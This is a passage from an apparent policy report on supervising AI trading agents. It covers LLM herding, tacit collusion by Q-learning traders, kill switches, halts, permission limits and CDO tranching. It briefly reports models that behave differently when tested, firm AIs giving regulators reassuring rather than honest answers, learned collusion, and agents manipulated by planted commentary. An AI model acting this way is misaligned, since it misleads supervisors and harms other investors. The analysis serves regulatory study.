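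AI speeds up both choices. If the banks' systems all decide to stay, they absorb the shock almost at once, but if they all decide to run, a crisis that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to smooth out small shocks and amplify large ones. A central bank would have trouble noticing this risk, because its standard indicators would show unusually calm markets until a crisis began.

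### How acceptable behaviour adds up badly

There is experimental evidence that agents can harm a market even when each one does what its owner wants. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which two trading programs receive an asset's true value. If that value is above the price, both can profit by buying, but heavy buying pushes up the price and reduces the profit on every unit. The programs would earn the most together if both bought little, although each has an incentive to buy more.

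The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error in which each program keeps a score for every action in every situation and mostly picks the action with the highest score. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. The researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times. In markets with little random trading by others, the programs learned to trade less aggressively. On an index where 0 is ordinary competition and 1 is a perfect cartel, they averaged about 0.75, and their profits were about 10 per cent higher than under competition.

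The programs restrained each other by reacting to the price. When the last price had moved far enough to suggest heavy trading, both programs traded aggressively for about two rounds and then resumed holding back. The aggressive trading hurt them both. When the researchers hid past prices from the programs, the index fell to zero.

In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs reached a similar result by mistake. When a bold but good trade lost money through bad luck, a program gave it a low score and stopped trying it, so the score was never corrected. Both programs became too cautious, and each gained from the other's caution.

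Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there is no such thing as collusion without agreement or intent. That is a reasonable point about the word, and probably about the law, but other investors get worse prices either way. The study's artificial set-up is a more serious limitation. The two programs used identical learning settings, took between 20 million and about 50 billion rounds to reach stable behaviour, and were far simpler than an agent built on a language model. Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. Still, a reviewer who examined either program alone would see it trading cautiously to maximise its own profit, and would have nothing to object to.

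The main worry about language models is herding, used loosely here to mean many agents trading the same way at once. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trade that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then measured how closely what remained moved together across models.

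If the residuals of N agents each have variance σ² and their average pairwise correlation is ρ, the variance of their average is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues measured σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010, so the average residual of a thousand such agents would vary about as much as that of two independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

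More capable models moved together more closely, and it made no significant difference whether the same company had built them. If this result holds, asking the twelve funds to use different suppliers would help less than one might expect. But the result comes from only seven models, and weak models may look independent partly because they answer erratically.

Agents that move together can also be good for a market. Ross and colleagues put language-model traders into a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The price followed the true value more closely as the share of language models among the traders rose. The researchers then told all the agents, through eight pieces of commentary in each round, that their estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only language models were trading, the average pricing error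 rose to between five and seven times its level when everyone traded at random. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the commentary was neutral.

The researchers ran each condition only three times. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so they were partly following instructions, which makes the experiment a better guide to deliberate manipulation than to an ordinary false rumour.

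The best evidence against the herding worry is a Federal Reserve paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025). It used language models to repeat a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded one after another. Each trader saw the earlier trades and a private signal that was right 70 per cent of the time. The professionals followed their own signal in 46 to 51 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, while the four models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, did so in 61 to 97 per cent. The professionals ignored their signal because of what others had done in about 20 per cent of decisions, and the models in 0 to 9 per cent. When the researchers told the models how to maximise profit, the models sometimes followed the crowd, though not readily.

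This is good news about imitation, but the twelve funds' agents read the same statement and reach the same conclusion without imitating one another. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, each trader had its own signal, which agents that share a supplier and a news feed may lack.

Other experiments suggest that the type of AI matters. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studies investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund. In its model, the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave. Suppose it has 100 investors with £1 each and must sell £1.20 of assets for every £1 it pays out. If 40 leave, the other 60 share £52, so each loses about 13 per cent. Investors therefore have a reason to leave if they expect others to.

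When the investment could default, Q-learning investors left far too often because a few bad losses taught them to avoid staying. Language models handled the default risk sensibly. But where either staying or leaving could make sense, copies with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and only some of them left. That is safer than all of them leaving at once, but it makes them harder for an authority to predict.

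### Tools for watching

To notice the twelve funds, an authority first needs to know which orders came from agents and which models those agents run on. European rules in force since 2018, which Britain kept when it left the EU, require firms to identify the algorithm behind each trade they report. But each firm chooses its own codes, so twelve funds that rent the same language model would appear as twelve unrelated algorithms. The identifiers the FSB suggests for agents would be much more useful to a market authority if they included the underlying model and its version.

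Investigators can use logs of orders and trades to reconstruct what happened, if someone can combine the logs from different firms. Arranging this can take years. The SEC called for a single record of American share and option orders in 2012, but brokers only started reporting to it in 2020.

Simulated markets let an authority look for trouble before it happens. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched the main official attempt, *Project Logos* (2026), on 4 June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It puts portfolio managers built on language models into an artificial market and compares their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. Because the researchers control the conditions, they can study how the agents interpret news, divide up their money and respond to limits, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.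 BIS's *Project Logos*, a poster on the project, adds that the researchers will study behaviour under stress and test ways to change it.

The launch material describes a design and a planned report, but contains no findings. The design is well suited to finding out which features of agents cause herding, but less suited to predicting a crash, because it covers how managers allocate portfolios, not how they trade from second to second. Breeden also noted that some models behave differently in tests than in real situations, which could undermine any simulation.

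Stress exercises involve real firms. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, finished in 2024, the Bank of England gave about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms a scenario of a severe ten-day market shock and asked what each would do. It then told them how the market had responded to their combined actions and asked again. A parliamentary committee has since asked for stress tests specifically about AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) told the committee in April that the Bank's wider stress testing would take account of AI scenarios.

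Danielsson and Uthemann want to connect the authority's AI directly to the firms' AI, which could turn an exercise that takes months into a routine check. The authority's system could query each firm's system about what it would do if government bonds fell by 5 per cent, add up the responses, send back the new price and repeat the query. The results might show, for example, that no firm sells after a fall of 4 per cent but every firm sells after a fall of 6 per cent. The firms would not have to hand over their data. Unlike a reviewer who uses AI to explain one firm's model, the authority only needs to know what the systems would do.

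However, a firm's AI may not answer honestly or accurately. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that firms will use AI to optimise against the rules, and a system that can predict that its answer could lead to tighter rules has a reason to give a reassuring one. An authority could compare past answers with what the firm did in small shocks, but it would still know little about how the firm would act in large ones.

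### Tools for stopping

A kill switch inside a firm is the most precise way to stop an agent. The European rules also require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The switch should be outside the agent, in the gateway that every order passes through, so that it works whatever the agent is trying to do. After the orders are cancelled, the firm still holds the shares it already owns, and somebody has to decide whether to sell them.

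A trading halt stops everybody. In the United States, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 share index pauses trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Separate price bands can pause trading in a single share for five minutes. A pause gives people time to check whether news explains the fall, and gives buyers time to find the money to buy at the lower price.

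It may also be possible to make the agents themselves less dangerous. Breeden asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims, and *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) suggests that regulators could put guardrails into agents' instructions. But if eight pieces of commentary can make an agent trade against good evidence, a paragraph about financial stability in its instructions may have little effect on what it does in a crisis.

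Danielsson and Uthemann also want central banks to lend automatically when market indicators cross set thresholds, because officials would be too slow. They argue that a private AI that predicts a slow response from the central bank will run earlier. The loans would require collateral, so that banks could not treat them as a licence to take risks. Such lending would address the cause of a run more directly than a halt, because a bank that knows it can borrow has less reason to run.

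### How containment worked in 2010, 2012 and 2016

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 per cent, much of it within a few minutes, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. According to the official report, a fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and sold them on to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading counted as volume, so the program sold faster.

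At 2:45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which supervises futures markets, published their explanation on 30 September, nearly five months later. It did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader in London whom American prosecutors charged in 2015 with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

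This is the best historical case for containment. A simple five-second pause in trading stopped the fall in futures, while experts took months to produce an explanation, which left out something prosecutors thought important. But the pause did not cover individual shares, some of which later traded for as little as a cent, and the market-wide halt was not triggered because its threshold was then a 10 per cent fall.

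Knight Capital, one of the largest American share dealers, shows what happens when a firm can't stop its own trading software. On 1 August 2012, it installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had old code, which the new settings accidentally switched on. That code began sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades and built up several billion dollars of unwanted positions. It lost more than $460 million.

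Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alerts. When engineers tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers malfunction too. A kill switch would have helped even if nobody knew which server was at fault. If the losses built up evenly, pressing it after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. A market-wide halt would not have helped, because the market as a whole hardly moved that day.

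China's experience with trading halts in January 2016 was much worse. Under rules that took effect on New Year's Day, a move of 5 per cent in the main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading. On 7 January, it fell by 5 per cent within about 13 minutes of the opening, and the fall reached 7 per cent a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

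### When to stop, and what stopping does

The Chinese case supports the objection that a halt can speed up selling. An investor who thinks the market is about to close has a reason to sell immediately, and as more investors sell, the price moves closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Defenders of halts can reply that China's limits were badly designed. They were low for such a volatile market, and the gap between 5 and 7 per cent was so small that the pause prompted traders to sell. American markets hit their 7 per cent limit on four days in March 2020, and the index did not reach the next limit, 13 per cent, on any of them. This reply is convincing for markets of human traders, but agents may be a harder case because they can all calculate the distance to the limit and act on it within the same second. For agents, automatic central bank lending might work better than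 a halt, since it gives them less reason to sell.

Stopping the agents can also remove buyers from the market. In May 2010, many firms' automated systems paused when they detected unusual prices, as their designers intended. With fewer firms willing to buy, prices fell further. Kill switches that are sensible individually can therefore cause harm together, just as sensible trading rules can. If the twelve funds all switched off their agents during a panic, the market might lose twelve buyers who would have noticed that the pump-maker's shares were cheap. To avoid this, an authority would have to know which agents were making things worse, which would require some of the understanding that this approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

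Somebody has to know when to stop trading, and a fixed threshold only partly avoids this problem. Danielsson (2026) argues that the state of the system matters more than the size of the shock, so a fall that is harmless on a calm day can be disastrous during a shortage of cash. An authority's AI might be a better guide than a fixed threshold. But Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, point out that crises are rare and unlike one another, which makes them hard for machines to learn from. In their later paper, they say that AI will be least reliable when decisions matter most.

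The best reply is that a halt doesn't have to be justified every time. A needless five-minute pause does little harm compared with a crash, so an authority can accept many false alarms. This argument holds for short pauses but not for closing a market for a day, when people may need to sell to pay their bills.

Trading halts and kill switches do little about the harm that Dou and colleagues found. Programs that have learned to trade less aggressively never cause a crash, so an authority has no obvious moment to stop them. It would have to notice that their profits were too high, and outside a simulation it does not know what profits would be under competition.

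### What containment takes for granted

The approach assumes that somebody can see the whole market. An authority in London may be able to combine the records of twelve British funds, but it cannot easily add those of American customers whose agents trade through Robinhood, or of agents on cryptocurrency exchanges abroad. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) describes how such private clients could worsen a fall in prices, though no single client is large enough to attract a supervisor's attention. If millions of them use advice agents built on a few models, the fall feeds into every agent's risk check, and the resulting sales push prices down further.

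It also assumes that the recent past is a fair guide to which agents are dangerous. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the history an authority can observe tends to leave out the worst outcomes. Two years without an incident may therefore be weak evidence of what a thousand agents running on the same model would do if somebody corrupted their shared data feed.

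Authorities would also need the people and computers to keep up. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, expects supervisors to fall further behind firms in their use of AI because they have less money and compete for the same experts. Supervisors may also rent the same models as the firms. Danielsson thinks most authorities and firms will run the same few models, and names the Bank of Korea, which uses a domestic model, as the exception among authorities. If an authority's AI misreads the pump-maker's statement in the same way as the twelve funds' agents, the authority is unlikely to warn of the error.

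Finally, containment assumes that harm shows up quickly in prices or orders, and that halting trading stops it. This is broadly true of shares, but much less true of complicated loans or derivatives that investors hold for years. A mistake in one of these may not affect its price until long after investors have bought it, when halting trading would only stop them from selling it.

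## The case for allowing only what supervisors can understand

A trading halt may come too late to undo a bad loan or derivative, so an authority could require firms to show what each product does before they sell it. Supporters of this approach want supervisors to permit only what they can understand, with firms responsible for explaining it.

Most detailed proposals date from the years after the 2008 financial crisis and concern banks and derivatives, not AI. Some would make firms justify each new product to an authority. Others would set limits so simple that they work even when nobody understands what goes on inside the firm. AI agents make explanations much harder to get, but simple limits would still largely work.

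### Simple rules for complicated banks

In *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech to a conference of central bankers, Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued that bank regulators should rely on simple rules, as a dog does when it catches a frisbee. The dog doesn't solve equations but runs so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. Andrew Haldane was then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, and Vasileios Madouros was an economist there.

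They were criticizing the Basel Accords, the international agreements on how much capital banks need. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The first accord, in 1988, was 30 pages long and sorted a bank's assets into five categories of risk. Later versions let large banks measure risk with their own models. By 2012, a large bank's calculations could involve estimating several million numbers, typically from 20 to 30 years of data for loans and less than five for trading.

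Such models fit random noise in past data along with the real patterns. Haldane and Madouros demonstrated this by using several models to forecast the volatility of an imaginary asset, which followed a known and fairly complicated formula. With less than about two years of data, a simple model did better than one with the correct formula, which had more numbers to estimate from the same few observations. The correct formula needed more than 100,000 days of data, or 400 years, to beat a much simpler one. The formula also stayed fixed throughout, unlike the behaviour of a real market.

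They also tested the idea on about 100 of the world's largest banks, of which 37 failed or needed government help in the crisis. The Basel rules compared each bank's capital with its assets after weighting every asset by its estimated risk. On this measure, the failed banks had looked no worse than the survivors. But their leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets and ignores risk, had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average.

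Haldane and Madouros therefore wanted to remove banks' own models from the capital rules, or at least put a floor under the models' results. They also wanted a charge on complexity and more outright prohibitions. They thought "Thou shalt not" was less likely to fail than "Thou shalt provided the internal model is correct". Under a leverage limit, a bank only has to show its supervisor that it has enough capital for its size before it grows further, not that its model is right.

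### Proposals for prior approval

In *License to Deal* (2012), the law professor Saule Omarova proposed that banks and other financial firms should need a licence from a new Financial Product Approval Commission before marketing each complex product. The firm would have to identify the product's users and show that they have a business need that existing products do not meet, and that this need significantly outweighs any use for speculation or for avoiding regulation. It would also have to prove that it can manage the product's risks and that the product does not pose an unacceptable risk to the financial system.

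Suppose a bank wants to sell a hedge fund a contract that pays the return on a basket of shares. Under Omarova's proposal, the commission would ask why the fund does not borrow money and buy the shares instead. If the only reason is that the contract lets the fund make a bigger bet with less money, the commission would refuse the bank a licence to sell it.

Omarova also saw that firms could combine several licensed products into something new. A complex trading strategy built this way might need a licence of its own.

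*An FDA for Financial Innovation* (Posner and Weyl, 2012) proposes a narrower test. Inventors of financial products would need approval from an agency similar to the FDA, which decides whether new medicines may be sold in the United States. Before selling a product, the inventor would have to show that people will probably use it more for hedging, which reduces a risk they already face, than for speculation, which adds one.

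Their example of hedging is someone with an income of $10,000 and a one in ten chance of losing it through illness. She can agree to pay an insurer $1,000 if she stays well and receive $9,000 if she falls ill, so she has $9,000 either way. The insurer breaks even on average. Someone who takes out the same policy on a stranger is only gambling, because the stranger's illness would not reduce their own income.

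To predict which use will dominate, the agency would estimate how many people face the risk the product covers. It could also check whether professional forecasters agree on the product's value, because people who agree have little reason to bet against one another. In doubtful cases, it could approve the product provisionally or limit sales to people who stand to lose from the risk, as the law already does for life insurance.

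This test has little to do with whether a product can be understood. A bet that a company will fail to repay its bonds is easy to explain, but Posner and Weyl would ban it for anyone who does not own the bonds.

Another law professor, Hilary Allen, made the proposal that comes closest to covering AI agents. In *Driverless Finance*, Allen (2020) argued that firms should get a regulator's approval for financial algorithms before using them. The developer would stress-test the algorithm, consider how it could affect the wider financial system, and report the findings to the regulator. The regulator would not require conclusive proof of safety, which Allen thinks nobody could provide. Much of the benefit might come before anyone applies, because a firm that expects to have trouble explaining a program may simplify it or drop it.

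Allen thinks regulators do not need to read a program's code, because they can learn more by running it in test mode and watching how it reacts. By one estimate Allen quotes, even a 1,000-line program can have more than a trillion trillion possible paths through it.

But Allen concedes that machine learning is harder, because even the programmers cannot explain how the finished system works. Regulators might start with a general duty to make such systems as predictable and explainable as the technology allows. They could also run war games to train firms' algorithms for a crisis, although Allen warns that training them all on the same scenarios could make them behave alike. The demand for understanding is therefore weakest for the systems most like AI agents.

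### Whether complexity itself does harm

Complicated products can have an innocent explanation. In a securitisation, a bank pools loans and sells claims on the repayments in tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. If the loans are poor, the bank needs a more complex structure to create a safe top tranche. Complex deals would then contain worse loans, but their top tranches would be no more likely to default than those of simpler deals.

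Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2019), in *Complexity in Structured Finance*, found that securities from more complex deals were more likely to default. They studied American securities sold between 1999 and 2007 and backed by home loans, mostly of lower quality. To measure a deal's complexity, they counted its tranches, its separate groups of loans and the pages in its documents, including those on the loans and on how the deal divided up the cash. The most complex deal had 68 tranches, ten groups of loans and a 391-page supplement to its prospectus.

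Among securities rated AAA, the top rating, those that were one standard deviation more complex had 18 per cent more defaults. A 2016 draft by Ghent and colleagues put the increase at 17 per cent, or 6.2 percentage points on top of the average default rate of 37 per cent by August 2013. Investors received no extra yield for this risk.

Poor loans do not seem to explain the result, because it hardly changed when the researchers accounted for loan performance. They suspect that complicated rules for dividing the cash helped issuers move money from the senior tranches to the junior ones, which issuers usually kept.

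This is good evidence against the innocent explanation, but it comes from one market and one crisis, and the number of pages is a rough measure of complexity. It also does not show that a limit would have helped. If issuers with something to hide write longer documents, a rule that shortens the documents may not make the issuers more honest. The study is stronger evidence against the idea that disclosure is enough, because the buyers were mostly large institutions with access to the documents.

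*Complexity and Loan Performance* (Furfine, 2014) found a similar pattern in about 40,000 commercial mortgages from 334 deals. Loans in more complex deals performed worse, and the securities' prices did not reflect this complexity. Ghent and colleagues point out that the innocent explanation also predicts worse loans in complex deals, so this is weaker support.

Ordinary savers may do no better than institutions. Claire Célérier and Boris Vallée, in *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017), analysed the payoff formulas of 55,000 investment products that banks sold to European households between 2002 and 2010. A typical product might advertise a return of 8 per cent a year, paid only if a share index stays above a certain level. Products that advertised higher returns tended to be more complex, riskier and more profitable for the banks.

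### What happened when regulators set limits

The longest trial of prior approval took place in the American futures markets. From 1974 to 2000, an exchange that wanted to list a new contract first had to convince the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) that businesses would use it to hedge risks or discover prices. Omarova says it is difficult to tell how strictly the CFTC applied this test. The CFTC rarely used its power to order changes to a contract, but exchanges paid attention to its comments because it had that power.

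In the 1990s, the exchanges complained that they were losing business because of delays. Foreign exchanges were entering the American market, and banks were selling similar derivatives privately without anyone's approval. In 1997 the CFTC introduced a fast track that approved certain contracts after ten days unless the agency objected. Congress abolished the approval requirement in 2000 and let exchanges certify their own contracts.

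Posner and Weyl note that the private derivatives market then grew from $95 trillion to $592 trillion by 2008. But this growth is weak evidence of what prior approval would have prevented, because the approval rule covered exchanges and much of the private market already fell outside it. It shows more clearly that a strict rule for one market is hard to keep when customers can get nearly the same product in another.

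The European Union has chosen narrower limits. Since 2019 its law has banned most resecuritisation, which means pooling slices of earlier deals instead of loans. In 2012 Omarova had suggested a presumption against such layers. The EU law also created a label for "simple, transparent and standardised" securitisations. To earn it, a seller has to meet conditions that include pooling loans of a similar type and showing investors how such loans have performed in the past. Banks that hold labelled securities need less capital for them.

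The ban prevented little resecuritisation, because investors had mostly abandoned it after 2008. The label did not restore the European market to its pre-crisis size. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the securitisation rules, partly because it thought they imposed too much paperwork on sellers and investors.

Bank regulators eventually took some of Haldane's advice. In December 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the accords, agreed to stop banks from using their own models to calculate capital for operational risk, the risk of losses from things like fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. The committee had found these models too complicated and their results too hard to compare, so it replaced them with a standard formula.

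The committee also set a floor for the results of the models that banks may still use. A bank's risk-weighted assets can no longer fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standard formulas. If the formulas give £100 billion and the bank's models give £60 billion, the bank has to use £72.5 billion. The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025 and plans to finish in 2030, so it is too early to judge the results.

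For trading, the committee let banks keep their models, but each desk must pass two tests to use one. The profits and losses in its risk model must stay close to those in the bank's pricing systems. Its daily losses also must not exceed the model's one-day-in-a-hundred estimate more than 12 times in a year, a lenient limit that is almost five times the number expected with a correct model. A desk that fails either test has to use the standard formula, which usually requires the bank to hold more capital.

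Like other backtests, this one would work on an AI model, but the EU and Britain have little experience with it because they have repeatedly postponed the new trading rules.

Regulators have protected retail customers most bluntly, by banning some products outright. A binary option pays a fixed sum if, say, a share price is above a certain level in five minutes, and nothing if it is not. Anybody can understand that, but few customers could tell whether the price was fair, and most lost money. The European Securities and Markets Authority banned sales to retail customers in July 2018, and national authorities replaced its ban with their own the next year. The European authority also warned that some firms were encouraging customers to register as professionals, which would put them outside its restrictions on binary options and similar products.

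### What simple limits cost

A regulator that refuses a product may also stop people from protecting themselves. Posner and Weyl say their agency would probably have blocked interest rate swaps when they were new. Suppose a company owes £10 million at a floating rate, and the rate rises from 4 to 7 per cent. Its annual interest rises from £400,000 to £700,000. With a swap, it pays a bank a fixed rate and receives the floating one, so it knows its costs in advance. The company cannot sell a loan that it owes, so it cannot hedge by selling one asset and buying another, which Posner and Weyl argue is just as easy for investors. It could take a fixed-rate loan instead if a lender offered one at a good price.

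The agency Posner and Weyl would set up would probably have blocked share options as well. Yet they think options may now do more good than harm, partly because option prices show how volatile investors expect the market to be, which is useful to central banks. An agency judging options when they were first introduced could hardly have known this. Posner and Weyl would let existing products stay because they think regulators and markets have had time to adapt to them.

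Simple rules also treat different risks as if they were the same. Two banks might each have £100 billion of assets and £4 billion of capital, but one holds short-term government bonds and the other holds loans to property developers. Both have a leverage ratio of 4 per cent, but a 5 per cent loss on the property loans would bankrupt the second bank. Property loans earn more in good years, so a leverage limit on its own gives the safer bank a reason to copy the riskier one.

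Haldane and Madouros acknowledge this problem, and some of their own evidence points to it. In their sample of about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. One possible reason is that these banks already faced a leverage limit and had responded by taking more risk. According to an opinion article in American Banker, about a third of the banks that failed in the crisis had leverage ratios above 10 per cent, far higher than the Basel minimum of 3 per cent.

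Complicated rules were partly a response to this weakness. According to a central banker's speech published by the BIS, regulators let banks use their own models because they thought the five risk categories in the 1988 rules had encouraged banks to move risk into whatever the rules counted as safe. Haldane and Madouros's answer is to apply the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio together, so that a bank that games one may still fail the other. This is sensible, though less simple than relying on one ratio.

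### What an authority could limit in an AI agent

An authority can make a securitisation easier to understand by requiring fewer tranches, but it has no similar way to reduce a language model to a few simple rules. The FSB has advised firms to consider simpler systems, and a fund can sometimes use one instead of a language model. But the fund then gives up an agent that can read company statements and write its own code.

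Approving each strategy does not look practical either. The CFTC received 15 new futures contracts between the spring and December of 1997. If a thousand funds each had an agent that proposed one new trading rule a week, an authority would get 52,000 applications a year. Under a fast track like the CFTC's, most rules would pass because nobody had read them in time, but many would stop being profitable during the review if the authority insisted on reading them all. Omarova worried that even the number of products designed by people could overwhelm regulators.

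An authority could instead approve the agent once, but the approval would be out of date as soon as the supplier changed the language model.

Haldane's kind of limit is more promising because it restricts what an agent may do rather than how it decides. The firm would give the supervisor a list of what the agent may trade, with how much money and how fast. Anything else would be forbidden until the firm made a case for adding it. The supervisor would have to understand the list, but not the agent. The software that checks orders before they reach the exchange could enforce most of these limits.

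Many firms already set such limits for themselves. Under this proposal, the supervisor would have the final say, so a firm that wanted to take more risk could not choose looser limits.

| Limit on | What it helps to prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted instruments | Losses greater than the money invested | Bad trades in permitted instruments |
| Leverage | Losses that fall on lenders, and forced sales to repay them | Borrowing hidden inside derivatives |
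| Position size | A large loss on one company | Many agents with the same small position |
| Rate of change | Sudden mass selling | Losses that build up slowly |

These limits depend on one another, as the fund that bought the pump-maker's shares can illustrate. Suppose its agent has £20 million and the following permission:

- It may buy shares in medium-sized British companies, but may not use derivatives or bet on falling prices.
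- It may not borrow.
- It may hold at most £1 million in any one company.
- It may sell at most £2 million of shares an hour.

A supervisor who knows nothing about the language model can work out the worst case. The fund can lose at most £20 million, unless it tops up the agent's account after a loss. If one company goes bankrupt, the fund loses no more than £1 million. If every share falls by 20 per cent, it loses £4 million.

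If the agent may instead borrow £4 for every £1 of its own and hold more in each company, it can buy £100 million of shares. The same 20 per cent fall would then lose all £20 million of its own money. A 30 per cent fall would cost £30 million, and the lender or the rest of the fund would have to bear the extra £10 million.

Derivatives can be even more dangerous. Suppose the agent sells options that give other investors the right to buy a million shares from it at £20 each. It receives £500,000 for them, or 50p per share, and under a poorly written rule this might count as a small position. If a takeover battle then pushes the price to £45, the agent has to buy shares at £45 and hand them over for £20. After counting the £500,000, it loses £24.5 million. A cap on position size is therefore of little use unless the list of permitted instruments is well chosen.

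Such a list can grow quickly, as it did at Robinhood. Under a permission rule, the broker would have had to justify options and cryptocurrency to the SEC before adding them.

The limit on selling mainly protects other investors. If twelve funds with the same permission all decide to sell, they can sell £24 million of shares in the first hour instead of £240 million. But a thousand such funds could still sell £2 billion. To keep the total to £100 million an hour, the authority would have to cut each agent's limit to £100,000, and a fund would then need almost five weeks to sell its £20 million portfolio. The authority therefore needs to know how many agents there are before it can set a sensible limit for each one.

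The fund would pay for this protection. Suppose it sells a tenth of its shares at the start of each trading hour, while prices fall each hour by 1 per cent of their original level. Its average sale price is 4.5 per cent below the original, so it receives £900,000 less than if it had sold everything at once without moving the market.

A fund might also try to evade the limits by running fifty agents instead of one, much as Omarova expected firms to split large deals to stay under a threshold. The limits would therefore have to apply to all of a fund's agents combined. They could also restrict changes to the agents, for instance by allowing one new trading rule a week and requiring new tests before any new language model is used.

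Even a well-designed permission fails to prevent a lot of harm. An agent could mislead other traders by placing orders it intends to cancel, without ever owning too many shares. The simulated programs that learned to trade less aggressively would also comply easily.

### What has to be true for limits to work

An authority has to be able to distinguish one product from another. Omarova thought this might determine whether her scheme was workable. It is fairly easy for ordinary shares, but gets harder if agents can write contracts with slightly different terms for every customer.

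Allowing only what supervisors can understand also requires power over the people who run the agents. Allen notes that some firms and programmers fall outside financial regulation and would be hard to bring under it. As a partial remedy, regulators could discourage banks from holding assets that do not meet regulatory standards, so that trouble elsewhere is less likely to spread to the banks. That would not protect a customer whose agent trades on an unregulated exchange abroad.

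The limits also have to survive lobbying. The CFTC once tried to get access to high-frequency traders' code and, according to Allen, gave up under pressure from the industry. Exceptions can make a simple ban complicated. Haldane and Madouros point out that the consultation on the Volcker rule, an American ban on banks trading for their own profit, was already 298 pages long.

The limits are justified only if the harm they prevent outweighs the benefits people give up. Allen openly puts financial stability ahead of efficiency. But nobody has good estimates of the harm or the benefits for AI agents, and the studies of complex securities do not provide them.

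Finally, supervisors have to be willing to refuse a profitable product once they understand that it is dangerous. If they would approve it anyway, making it easier to understand will not help much.

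## Whether supervisors failed before 2008 because they did not understand CDOs

Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) are the usual example of a product that did enormous damage because the authorities did not understand it. A CDO is a pool of debts that a bank sells in tranches. Before 2008, banks filled many of these pools with bonds backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit.

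Some supervisors missed the danger before 2008 because CDOs were too hard to understand. Others, along with bankers and rating agencies, understood enough but lacked the incentive, the authority or the will to act. The first failure is a good reason to restrict AI agents that nobody can explain, but better explanations would have done little to prevent the second.

### How a bank makes a safe claim from risky loans

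*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses two loans to show how tranching works. Each loan has a 10 per cent chance of default, in which case it pays nothing, and otherwise it pays $1. A bank pools the loans and sells two tranches that each promise $1. The junior tranche takes the first loss, so it fails if either borrower defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both do.

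If the defaults are independent, both borrowers default with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, and at least one defaults with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. The two probabilities still add up to 20 per cent, as they did for the loans, so the bank has moved nearly all of the risk into the junior tranche without removing any of it.

If the borrowers always default together, perhaps because they work at the same factory, both tranches fail 10 per cent of the time and the senior tranche is no safer than a loan. Real borrowers are somewhere between this case and independence. If each loan defaults with probability p and the correlation between the defaults is ρ, both default with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). A correlation of 0.2 therefore raises the senior tranche's risk of failing from 1 to 2.8 per cent, although neither loan has become riskier.

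Few investors want a tranche that fails 19 per cent of the time. The bank can put the junior tranches of two pools into a new pool and divide it in the same way. The new senior tranche fails only if both of the old junior tranches fail. If the pools are independent, the probability of this is 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6 per cent, so the new senior tranche is much safer than the original loans.

Now suppose the bank misjudged the borrowers, and the loans really default 20 per cent of the time. The junior tranches then fail 36 per cent of the time, and the new senior tranche 13 per cent.

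| Probability of failure | Loans default 10% of the time, independently | Loans default 10% of the time, always together | Loans default 20% of the time, independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior tranche | 19% | 10% | 36% |
| Senior tranche | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Senior tranche of a pool of two junior tranches | 3.6% | 10% | 13% |

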